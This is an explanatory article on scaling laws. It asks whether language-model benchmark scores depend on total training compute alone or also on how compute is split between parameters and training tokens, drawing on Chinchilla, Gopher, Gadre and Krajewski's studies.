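# Do language model benchmark scores depend only on total training compute, or separately on model size and training tokens?

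## What does it mean for a benchmark score to depend only on training compute?

A large language model predicts text by computing a probability for every possible next token, a word or fragment of a word, given the text so far. Developers train the model by running a large amount of text through it in batches and adjusting it after each batch to improve its predictions. The scale of training is measured by model size (N), which is the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, in the model, and training tokens (D), which is the number of tokens that go through the model in training.

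Developers choose model size and the number of training tokens separately, and the ratio between them has varied enormously. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, Gopher at 280 billion and 300 billion, and the paper's own model, Chinchilla, at 70 billion and 1.4 trillion. That is about 1.7, 1.1 and 20 tokens per parameter, respectively. Meta later trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

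Training compute (C) is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Every training token requires operations, and a larger model requires more of them per token, so C increases with both model size (N) and the number of training tokens (D).

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. A model can get some answers right by luck. The average score from random guessing, called the chance level, is 25% on a test with four options per question and close to zero when the model has to produce a number or computer code.

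Many forecasts of benchmark scores use C and leave out N and D. These forecasts rely on the compute-only assumption that N and D affect the score only through C, which is an empirical claim and could be false. If it is true, a small model trained on a lot of text should score the same as a large model trained on little, provided both use the same total number of operations in training.

### Where C = 6ND comes from

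The standard estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues derived it in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) by counting the operations in a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Most of a transformer's parameters are in large matrices. To process one token, the computer multiplies each of these parameters by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total. This forward pass therefore takes about 2N operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter.

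Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how to change each parameter. It takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass because each layer needs two matrix products instead of one. One product carries the error signal back to the previous layer, and the other gives the corrections for the layer's own parameters. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth-observation data, counts 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 operations per parameter per token for a single layer. For N parameters and D tokens, the total is 6ND operations.

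The estimate is rough partly because it leaves out some of the compute used by attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the passage. Kaplan and colleagues give the ratio of this omitted compute to the rest as the passage length divided by twelve times the network's width. For one network they discuss, with a width of 1,600 and passages of 1,024 tokens, the ratio is about 5%. Hoffmann and colleagues made a fuller count for six models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals ranged from 1% below 6ND to 10% above it.

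Researchers also differ on what to include in N. Kaplan and colleagues exclude the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, while Hoffmann and colleagues include them. In a toy network with two layers and a width of 128, the embedding table is about sixteen times as large as everything else, so the choice greatly changes N. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the table adds only about 5%. When D is used to compute C, text that goes through the model twice counts twice. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, N is the number of active parameters.

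None of this matters much when using the formula to compare budgets, which range over many powers of ten. The formula's important property here is that, at a fixed C, a developer who doubles N has to halve D.

### The compute-only law

The most common way to turn compute into a benchmark score is an S-shaped curve:

score = g + (1 − g) × logistic(a + b log C)

Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) write the law in this form in *Sloth* when they describe earlier work. The chance level is g, and 1 − g is the gap between guessing and a perfect score. The logistic function, logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any number z into a fraction between 0 and 1. Because the law uses the logarithm of compute (to base ten in what follows), each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount, b, to z, whether it is from 10^21 to 10^22 operations or from 10^23 to 10^24. Changing a shifts the whole curve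 towards smaller or larger compute budgets. An analyst estimates a and b from the scores of existing models, and can either estimate g in the same fit or set it from the number of answer options.

On a benchmark with four options, g is 0.25, and the law gives a score of 34% when z is −2, 62.5% when z is 0, and 91% when z is 2. The same step in log C therefore raises the score a lot in the middle of the curve and very little near either end. If s is the score with guessing removed, (score − g)/(1 − g), then ln(s/(1 − s)) = a + b log C, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds s/(1 − s) by e^b.

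Analysts like to use compute as a single input because it lets them plot models with different sizes and amounts of training data on one axis. *Retrieval Capabilities of Large Language Models Scale with Pretraining FLOPs* (2025) describes FLOPs as a "hardware-agnostic metric" that rises with both model size and data. With a curve of scores against compute, forecasters can predict future scores from guesses about the compute of future training runs, and analysts can compare the scores different developers achieve with the same compute. Legislators also use training compute, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has capabilities serious enough to pose systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

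Kaplan and colleagues proposed a law relating compute alone to pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token on held-out text. The law holds only for models of the optimal size for their compute budget. Benchmark forecasters often apply the same idea to existing models, regardless of the model size (N) and number of training tokens (D) their developers chose.

### Owen's forecasts, and whether they adjust for the split

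David Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) relates compute to scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Owen could predict aggregate performance but not performance on individual tasks. His curves don't depend on who built the model. Polo and colleagues report that his best-performing versions use the same a and b for every model family (models of several sizes that one developer builds with largely the same data and recipe), and either set g to zero or fit a similar offset. This makes his law easy to apply to a model that nobody has trained yet, but any difference in data quality between developers becomes part of the forecast error.

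Later papers disagree about what Owen's input is. Polo and colleagues place him among those who let N and D matter only through 6ND. Pimpale and colleagues credit him with the method they use, which replaces the real training budget, C, with "scaled" FLOP. To compute scaled FLOP, they put a model's N and D into the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, then find the smallest budget that could reach the same loss with the best split between size and data.

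Their reason is that many developers overtrain, using more tokens per parameter than would minimise pretraining loss for the same compute, because a smaller model is cheaper to run after training. Raw compute overstates how good such a model is, since the same compute could have reduced the loss further with a larger model and fewer tokens.

Pimpale and colleagues' account is probably right. They give the calculation step by step and repeat the attribution, whereas Polo and colleagues cover several papers in a single sentence. If so, Owen adjusts for over- and undertrained models, and his law is not strictly compute-only. Two models with equal C get different scaled figures unless the loss formula gives them equal loss. He still combines N and D into one number, which represents predicted loss rather than operations.

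Pimpale and colleagues also tested how well scaled compute forecasts scores. They took 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of results, fitted curves to the earlier releases and predicted the later releases' scores on six benchmarks. The typical error (root mean square) was about 10 percentage points when they predicted from compute and about 7 when they used a composite of each model's scores on the other benchmarks. For frontier models, those that no model with less compute had beaten, the error was about 12 points with compute and 12.5 with release date, so compute was barely the better predictor on this sample. Pimpale and colleagues warn that there are few frontier models and that the errors are noisy.

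### Ruan and colleagues: one curve per family

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead let both a and b vary from one family to the next in their law. They collected 77 base models (models before any training to follow instructions) from 21 families, and estimated C as 6ND wherever developers had published N and D. They made no correction for how compute was split between N and D.

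Their data included eight benchmarks, among them MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). They extracted the scores' principal components, which are weighted combinations of benchmarks that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component is close to an overall average and accounts for nearly 80% of the variation. The first three together account for about 97%.

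Within a family, the first component rises almost linearly with log C. A linear fit explains more than 90% of the variance in each of the twelve families plotted. But the slopes differ widely between families. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.52 to the component in Meta's Llama-2 family and 0.13 in its older OPT family.

Those straight lines give very little support to the compute-only assumption. Meta trained every size of Llama-2 on the same 2 trillion tokens, so within that family C changes only because N does, and a straight line against log C is also a straight line against log N. Scores from such a family can't show whether a tenfold increase in tokens would have had the same effect as a tenfold increase in model size.

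Ruan and colleagues compared two methods of forecasting benchmark scores. One fitted a single compute curve to all model families. The other predicted each score from the principal components of the same model's results on other benchmarks. They fitted both methods to weaker models and tested them on stronger ones. The cut-off was usually 8.4 × 10^22 operations, the training compute of the smallest Llama-2, which left 47 models to fit and 30 to predict. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the cut-off to a quarter of that. The table shows typical errors in percentage points, converted from their mean squared errors on the held-out models.

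| BIG-Bench task | Error from training compute | Error from other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

An error of 35 points is close to useless as a forecast. The paper attributes the poor result to training FLOPs not being comparable across families. That is surely part of the reason, but the comparison between the two methods is also uneven, because the second needs an existing model's scores on several other benchmarks. FLOPs may not be comparable because developers differ in the quality of their text, their training recipes, and how they divide a budget between N and D. The pooled curve's poor fit does not separate these causes.

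### The assumption as a restriction on a larger law

To isolate the split, an analyst can give N and D their own terms. Replace a + b log C inside the logistic function with

a + b1 log N + b2 log D + b3 (log N)(log D)

Polo and colleagues use this form for latent skills, which are unobserved abilities they infer from correlations between scores on different benchmarks. Since log C = log 6 + log N + log D, the term b log C gives log N and log D the same coefficient, b, and adds a constant that can be absorbed into a. The compute-only law is therefore the special case in which b1 = b2 and b3 = 0. Anyone with enough models can test these conditions by estimating the three coefficients.

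The first equation means that multiplying the parameters by ten is worth exactly as much as multiplying the tokens by ten. With b3 at zero, the expression b1 log N + b2 log D is the same as

½(b1 + b2) log(ND) + ½(b2 − b1) log(D/N)

and the second half of that is the part a compute-only law throws away. The test therefore asks whether tokens per parameter help to predict the score once compute is known. The other coefficient, b3, allows the value of extra parameters to depend on how much text there is. If b3 is positive, scores at a fixed budget trace a hump as the developer moves from small models with much data to large models with little, and some split in between may be the best. If b3 is negative they trace a valley.

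Suppose one model has 8 billion parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens, while another has 80 billion parameters and is trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Training each takes 6ND = 7.2 × 10^23 operations. The first has 1,875 tokens per parameter, close to Llama 3 8B, and the second has 18.75, close to Chinchilla. Despite this difference, the compute-only law predicts the same score for both on any given benchmark, whatever a, b and g are. For example, on a four-option test with the invented values a = −23 and b = 1, it predicts 78% for both.

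Without the restriction, log N rises by 1 and log D falls by 1 from the small model to the large one, so z changes by (b1 − b2) plus about 2.3 times b3. If b3 is zero, b1 exceeds b2 by 0.4 (another invented figure), and the small model still scores 78%, the large one scores 83%. If b2 exceeds b1 by 0.4 instead, the large model scores lower than the small one. Near the top or bottom of the curve, the same difference in coefficients would barely change the score, so an easy or nearly impossible benchmark can make the assumption look better than it is.

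Comparing Llama 3 8B with Chinchilla would not show whether scores depend only on compute, because different companies trained them in different years on different text. A fair test needs models that differ only in how their compute was divided between model size and training tokens, or enough public models to separate the effect of that division statistically from the effects of other differences.

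## When is total compute a good enough summary?

Training compute summarises a model well when all developers divide their compute in the same way. Suppose every model in a sample has the same number of tokens per parameter, M = D/N. Then D = MN and C = 6MN², which gives

N = √(C/(6M)) and D = √(CM/6)

When M is constant, C determines both N and D, so any formula for a benchmark score in terms of N and D can be rewritten in terms of C alone.

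The law with separate coefficients has b1 for log N and b2 for log D. At constant M, each tenfold increase in compute raises both log N and log D by a half. If b3 is zero, the score follows a compute-only curve with b = ½(b1 + b2), which fits perfectly even if b1 is three times b2. A good fit to models with the same M therefore doesn't show that parameters and tokens are interchangeable. The curve will still forecast well as long as developers keep M the same in future models.

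Total compute can be a good enough summary even when M varies, as long as some rule ties D to N. From about 2020 to 2022, many developers used about 300 billion tokens regardless of model size. Besides GPT-3 and Gopher, Hoffmann and colleagues list Jurassic-1 at 300 billion and the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG at 270 billion. Always choosing the compute-optimal split is another such rule. Schaeffer (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, proved that a law in parameters and tokens reduces to a law in compute alone when every model has the compute-optimal split.

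Researchers who train all their models at one ratio of tokens to parameters can't tell from those models how a different ratio would perform. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested whether 24 published sets of experiments covered enough ratios to extrapolate from, and 13 did not. Some used only one ratio, such as 100 tokens per parameter.

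### The Chinchilla loss law

Working out what happens when M varies requires a law that treats N and D separately. The best-known one is for pretraining loss, L, and comes from the Chinchilla paper by Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even with perfect training. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the five constants by training over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens.

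Their published constants fit their own data poorly. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 245 training runs from a figure in the original paper, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot. They dropped five outliers with very few tokens per parameter and refitted the law to the rest:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Besiroglu and colleagues trace the discrepancy to two mistakes. Hoffmann and colleagues rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the token term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program also stopped before finding the best values, because they averaged the errors over the training runs instead of summing them. They have since confirmed this.

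The mistakes change the estimated best split of compute between model size and training tokens. The original constants imply that about 70 tokens per parameter is best. The refitted constants imply about 20, which agrees with the other two methods in the original paper and with the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

### Deriving the compute-optimal split

At a fixed budget, a developer who increases N by 1% has to cut D by about 1%. The parameter term A/N^α then shrinks by about α per cent of itself, and the token term B/D^β grows by about β per cent of itself. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel:

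αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving for N gives

N_opt = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D_opt = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/(βB))^(1/(α+β))

If α equals β, both powers of C are ½ and the best M is the same at every budget. With the refitted constants, the powers are 0.51 for N and 0.49 for D, so the best M falls by only about 6% for each tenfold increase in compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also attributes the nearly constant ratio to α and β being close. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) set α and β equal in a fit to C4, a collection of web text. Under that fit, the best use of Gopher's compute budget is 70 billion parameters and 1.37 trillion tokens, or about 20 tokens per parameter.

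A developer who follows the law is therefore close to the constant-ratio case. Along the best split, compute alone predicts the loss, because the reducible loss (L − E, the part that more training can remove) is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), or C^(−0.178) with the refitted constants.

### What the split costs in the two-model example

Consider again the two hypothetical models that each take 7.2 × 10^23 operations to train. The refitted law gives them different losses.

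| | 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 80 billion parameters, 1.5 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per parameter | 1,875 | 18.75 |
| E | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Parameter term | 0.173 | 0.078 |
| Token term | 0.032 | 0.073 |
| Predicted loss | 2.022 | 1.968 |

The 80-billion-parameter model is almost exactly at the best split for this budget, which is 81 billion parameters and 1.48 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is lower by 0.054, so it gives the actual next token about 5.5% more probability on (geometric) average.

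The gap of 0.054 corresponds to a large difference in compute. It is small next to a loss of about 2, but most of that loss is E, which no amount of training removes. With the best split between parameters and tokens, a developer could match the small model's loss using about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, less than a fifth of the budget. A developer who kept to 1,875 tokens per parameter would need about 5.7 times the budget to match the large model. If the model stayed at 8 billion parameters, no amount of extra text would be enough, because its parameter term (0.173) exceeds the large model's entire reducible loss (0.151).

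These figures are rough. Fifteen trillion tokens is thirty times as many as in the longest runs used to fit the law. With the original unrounded constants, the gap would be only 0.029, equivalent to a little over twice the compute. The form of the law may also be wrong. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), it describes the original runs well but predicts held-out runs less accurately the further their compute is from that of the runs used to fit it. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a law in which the effects of N and D depend on each other. On one large set of runs, the Chinchilla form had about three times the alternative's error when predicting larger models and about twice its error when predicting longer training. The two were about equally accurate on the most distant predictions.

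A lower loss doesn't guarantee a higher score on every benchmark. Still, Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks with the same compute and a quarter of the parameters, so the split between model size and training tokens probably matters for at least some benchmarks.

### Overtraining raises the curve but keeps its slope

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, rewrote the Chinchilla law in terms of compute and tokens per parameter. They assumed that α equals β and substituted the expressions for N and D at the start of this section. Writing η for α/2, this gives

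L = E + (pM^η + qM^(−η)) × C^(−η)

where p = A × 6^η and q = B × 6^η. On a plot of log(L − E) against log C, each value of M gives a straight line with slope −η. Changing M changes the bracket and so moves the line up or down, but it has no effect on the slope. Ten times the compute reduces the reducible loss by the same percentage at 20 tokens per parameter as at 640.

This helps anyone who wants to use compute alone, because the rate at which loss falls with compute at one ratio also applies at another. The forecaster only has to correct for the height of the line. If α and β differ slightly, as in the refit, the lines at constant M bend a little because the parameter and token terms shrink at different rates.

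Gadre and colleagues tested the formula on 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three collections of web text at 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. The runs at 5 tokens per parameter didn't fit the trend. The researchers suspect that settings they had tuned at 20 tokens per parameter didn't suit such short training.

The loss formula was fitted to only five small models, four trained at 20 tokens per parameter and one at 320. The fifth was needed because runs at a single M can determine the value of the bracket but can't separate p from q. The fitted formula predicted the loss of two much larger runs to within 0.7%. One was a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens (M = 640), which took over 300 times as much compute as all the runs in the fit. The other was a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens (M = 20). An error of 0.7% is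 small enough to be useful here, since the gap in the two-model example is about 2.7% of the loss.

They then converted predicted loss into the average error rate on 17 benchmarks, using a curve that levels off at a maximum error rate when loss is high and drops more and more steeply as loss falls. They had chosen benchmarks on which at least one 154-million-parameter model beat chance by ten percentage points. For models trained on RedPajama, one of the three collections, the predicted average error rate was within 0.05% of the true value for the 6.9-billion-parameter model and within 3.6% for the heavily overtrained one. (These are percentages of the error rate itself, not percentage points.)

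The 0.05% error is partly luck. For models trained on RefinedWeb, another of the collections, the error was 2.9%. When Gadre and colleagues removed a single 1.4-billion-parameter model from the RedPajama fit, the error rose from 0.05% to 10.6%. Individual benchmarks were much harder to predict than the average. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage, the prediction was off by 26% to 82% depending on the training text. The experiment is therefore good evidence that C and M together predict loss and average performance, but weak evidence about any particular benchmark.

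### Small changes near the best split hardly matter

Even when developers use different ratios, loss differs little if all the ratios are close to the best one. Near the best split, adding parameters lowers the loss by almost as much as the matching cut in tokens raises it, so small changes in the ratio have little effect. With the refitted constants and 7.2 × 10^23 operations of training compute, doubling M from 18 to 37 tokens per parameter adds only 0.001 to the loss, which could be offset with about 4% more compute. A tenfold increase in M adds 0.013, equivalent to wasting over a third of the compute. Gadre and colleagues also found that models at 10, 40 and 80 tokens per parameter were roughly as good as those at 20 for the same compute.

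Meta chose the size of its largest Llama 3 model by extrapolating from smaller ones, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters at compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 operations and found the best split between parameters and tokens at each budget. Extrapolating to 3.8 × 10^25 operations gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. Because loss became flatter around the minimum as the budget grew, Meta concluded that the exact split mattered little, and trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 per parameter.

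The Chinchilla law explains the flattening. Missing the best M by a given factor increases the reducible loss by the same percentage at every budget, but the reducible loss shrinks as compute grows. With the refitted constants, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the extra loss from a given miss by about a third. The miss still wastes the same share of compute at large budgets, even though the curve is flatter there.

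### How far apart are the ratios of released models?

Meta's smaller models are far from the flat region. Meta deliberately overtrained Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, using about 15 trillion tokens for each. That is 1,875 tokens per parameter for the 8B model and 214 for the 70B model.

Other developers have done the same. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) collected parameter and token counts for 257 base models from their developers' reports. The table gives the paper's median ratios of training tokens to parameters for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The last two columns use the refitted Chinchilla law at a budget of 7.2 × 10^23 operations, where the best ratio is about 18.

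| Size of dense model | Median tokens per parameter | Extra loss compared with the best split | Compute used, as a multiple of what the best split needs for the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 billion | 210 | 0.014 | 1.7 |
| 1 to 10 billion | 1,040 | 0.041 | 3.8 |
| Below 1 billion | 6,800 | 0.091 | 14 |

For mixture-of-experts models, the median is 1,640 tokens per active parameter.

The multiples in the last column are probably too high for recent models. Meta's experiments put the best ratio of tokens per parameter for its largest budget at about 41 instead of 18, and the best ratio depends on the training text. A higher best ratio would bring all three groups closer to it. The differences between the groups are still informative, and they are systematic because smaller models tend to have more tokens per parameter.

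This biases compute-only forecasts. Larger models usually have larger compute budgets, so in a sample of public models the split between model size and training tokens tends to improve as compute grows. Some of the improvement along a curve of loss against compute then comes from the better split, which makes the slope too steep to be the effect of compute alone. If developers of the largest models already use nearly the best split, future models won't get that extra improvement, and the curve will predict lower losses than they reach.

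Total compute is a good enough summary for forecasting the overall trend across many models. Their compute budgets can differ by a factor of a million, and over that range a twofold or fourfold error in effective compute hardly changes the trend. The same error is serious when someone compares two models with similar budgets, or uses the difference in their scores to judge whose data or training methods are better.

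Individual models differ more than the medians. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) reports that the Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 3 7B on 6 trillion tokens, or about 857 per parameter. Liquid AI trained a 350-million-parameter model on 28 trillion tokens, according to its announcement, *LFM2.5-350M* (2026). That is 80,000 tokens per parameter, over 2,000 times the ratio of the largest Llama 3.

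By the 6ND formula, training LFM2.5-350M took about 5.9 × 10^22 operations, though this figure is approximate because the model is not a standard transformer. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, the best use of that compute would be to train a model with about 22 billion parameters on 440 billion tokens. A law based only on total compute predicts the same benchmark scores for both models.

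## At equal compute, do scores change with the split between size and data?

On most benchmarks, scores change with the split between size and data, and in the best-known case they change a lot. To test this directly, researchers train models with the same compute C, divide it differently between parameters N and training tokens D, and compare the scores (an IsoFLOP comparison). Comparing only pretraining losses isn't enough, because a benchmark could have a different best ratio of tokens to parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimising training loss at a fixed budget.

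A fair comparison also needs runs that complete their training schedules. Developers usually lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, on a schedule planned for the whole run. A model stopped halfway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ended at that point. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every model and took losses from partway through. Hoffmann and colleagues think this made short runs look worse than they would have with shorter schedules, which contributed to the conclusion that extra compute should go mostly into larger models.

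### Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind built Chinchilla to test whether Gopher was too large for its compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated from smaller runs that the best model for that budget would have 40 to 70 billion parameters. They gave Chinchilla 70 billion, a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. The table gives both models' scores in per cent, ordered by Chinchilla's gain over Gopher.

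| Benchmark | Gopher | Chinchilla | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 52.8 | 67.0 | 14.2 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 29.5 | 43.6 | 14.1 |
| RACE-m (reading comprehension) | 75.1 | 86.8 | 11.7 |
| BIG-Bench (average of 62 tasks) | 54.4 | 65.1 | 10.7 |
| MMLU (average of 57 subjects) | 60.0 | 67.6 | 7.6 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 10.1 | 16.6 | 6.5 |
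| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 70.1 | 74.9 | 4.8 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 79.3 | 83.7 | 4.4 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 74.5 | 77.4 | 2.9 |
| HellaSwag (most plausible continuation) | 79.2 | 80.8 | 1.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 81.8 | 81.8 | 0.0 |

The scores for RACE-m and MMLU come from prompts with a few worked examples, and those for TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and Natural Questions from prompts with none.

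By the 6ND formula, training Gopher took 5.0 × 10^23 operations and training Chinchilla took 5.9 × 10^23, or 17% more, although the paper treats the two budgets as equal. This difference is far too small to explain the scores. For 17% more compute to produce the gain on MMLU, each tenfold increase in compute would have to multiply the odds of a correct answer, after correcting for guessing, by over 400.

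The gain also varies a lot between benchmarks, and Gopher's starting scores don't explain why. After adjusting for guessing, Gopher scores about 64% on PIQA, which has two options per question, and 67% on RACE-m, which has four. It had similar room to improve on both, but Chinchilla gained nothing on PIQA and almost 12 points on RACE-m. A correction that treats Chinchilla as Gopher with some extra compute would have to assume that scores rise much faster with compute on RACE-m than on PIQA.

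Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on eight of the 119 MMLU subjects and BIG-Bench tasks. Four of the eight test mathematics or logic (college mathematics, formal logic, mathematical induction and logical arguments). Eight tasks are too few to tell whether a larger model trained on less text, like Gopher, is better at formal reasoning, and a few reversals among 119 comparisons are likely by chance.

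Chinchilla also scored higher than MT-NLG on LAMBADA, HellaSwag, Winogrande and BoolQ, and 0.2 points lower on PIQA. MT-NLG's training took about 46% more operations by the 6ND formula and used only half a token per parameter. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one with Gopher, because other developers trained MT-NLG on different text.

### What else differed between the two models

Gopher and Chinchilla are not a perfectly controlled pair. Hoffmann and colleagues list several other changes:

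- They trained Chinchilla with AdamW, a variant of the Adam method that they had used for Gopher to compute each parameter's adjustment. AdamW gives a lower loss and better benchmark scores after fine-tuning.
- They changed the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. About 94% of the possible tokens stayed the same, but the new version represents mathematics and chemistry better.
- They drew on the same text collection, MassiveText, in slightly different proportions.
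- They kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training.
- They used a higher learning rate and smaller batches.

Most of these changes probably helped Chinchilla, so the table overstates the effect of the split. Chinchilla's larger training set was also more likely to contain text from the tests. Hoffmann and colleagues note this problem for measures of how well the models predict text, and put more weight on MMLU, BIG-Bench, factual questions and common-sense tests, where they think such overlap matters less.

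Even so, the split is probably the main cause of the difference. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted the direction of the result from hundreds of smaller runs before training Chinchilla. The refitted Chinchilla loss law also gives Chinchilla a lower loss (1.974) than Gopher (2.000). According to that law, DeepMind could have matched Gopher's loss with half the compute at the best split. But two models can't show how scores change between or beyond their ratios of 1.1 and 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers acknowledge that they had only these two comparable runs at large scale.

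### Apple's runs at five ratios

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) provide a much better controlled set of models in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They ran 130 training experiments at Apple, with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens, at ratios of about 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 tokens per parameter. All the models have the same basic design and tokenizer. The training text for the main experiments was 75% web pages, 15% computer code and 10% mathematical reasoning. They tuned the learning rate on a small model and carried the result over to larger ones, and they increased the batch size with the square root of the number of training tokens.

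They tested each model at the end of its run on twelve benchmarks:

- ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and SciQ (school science)
- PIQA, HellaSwag and Winogrande (common sense)
- TriviaQA and WebQS (factual questions)
- LAMBADA (last word of a passage)
- GSM8K (school mathematics)
- HumanEval and LBPP (programming)

Their list of runs includes five models with almost the same compute, one at each ratio. The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, gives the loss that the refitted Chinchilla law predicts for each model.

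| Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Compute (10^21 operations) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.05 | 72.6 | 10 | 3.07 | 2.220 |
| 5.35 | 102.7 | 19 | 3.30 | 2.212 |
| 3.57 | 145.2 | 41 | 3.11 | 2.219 |
| 2.53 | 205.3 | 81 | 3.12 | 2.228 |
| 1.73 | 290.4 | 168 | 3.01 | 2.246 |

The law was fitted to different text, so only the gaps between the models are informative. The largest gap is 0.034, or a little under 0.03 after allowing for the small differences in compute. That is about as large as the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, so these ratios are far enough apart for the split to have a visible effect on scores. Krajewski and colleagues released the scores of all their models, so anyone can compare these five directly.

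### A law for one ratio

Instead of comparing models pair by pair, Krajewski and colleagues fitted laws to many runs at once. They started with the runs at 20 tokens per parameter. If Q is the score with guessing removed, their law is

−log Q = K/C^γ

where K and γ are positive constants that differ between benchmarks. (The paper calls them A and α, but those letters have another use below.) The score approaches zero when compute is very small and 100% when it is very large, with an S-shaped rise in between. Each tenfold increase in compute divides −log Q by 10^γ. If γ is 0.3, for example, −log Q halves, so the score becomes its own square root. A benchmark at 25% would rise to 50%, then 71%, then 84%.

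The analysis estimated the chance level on multiple-choice tests by averaging the scores of ten tiny models instead of using the number of options. It excluded runs that scored less than five percentage points above chance because those scores were noisy.

They then fitted the law to runs with at most 6 × 10^21 operations and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over the twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ to 5.6 on GSM8K. A more flexible curve with six constants had a higher average error of 2.5 points, though it had a lower error on six of the twelve benchmarks.

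The researchers also trained a set of models on C4 web text, at the same ratio and with 44 different budgets. The law again fitted well on the eight benchmarks where models scored more than ten points above chance, so its form doesn't depend on the original mixture of training text. But scores on mathematics and programming stayed near chance, because C4 has little text of either kind. The law's constants therefore apply to only one mixture of text, and a forecaster can't use them for another developer's models.

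### A law for all five ratios

To cover the other ratios, Krajewski and colleagues replaced compute with separate terms for model size and training tokens:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

This is the Chinchilla loss law without the constant E. Dropping E means assuming that a model with unlimited compute could answer every question correctly. That is not quite true, because some benchmarks contain mislabelled or ambiguous questions, so the paper also gives a version with a maximum score below 100%.

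The fit excluded every run with more than 6 × 10^21 operations and every run at 160 tokens per parameter. The law's mean absolute error was 0.009 on the runs in the fit and 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points, on the excluded runs. The law therefore extrapolated both to larger budgets and to a ratio of tokens to parameters twice as high as any in the fit.

The two laws are compatible because the compute law covers only one ratio of tokens to parameters, at which C determines both N and D. At that ratio, if α equals β, the two-input law reduces to K/C^γ, with γ equal to α/2. As in Gadre and colleagues' version of the loss law, the ratio changes K, and so the height of the curve, but not the exponent. The good fit at 20 tokens per parameter doesn't show how far apart the curves for different ratios are.

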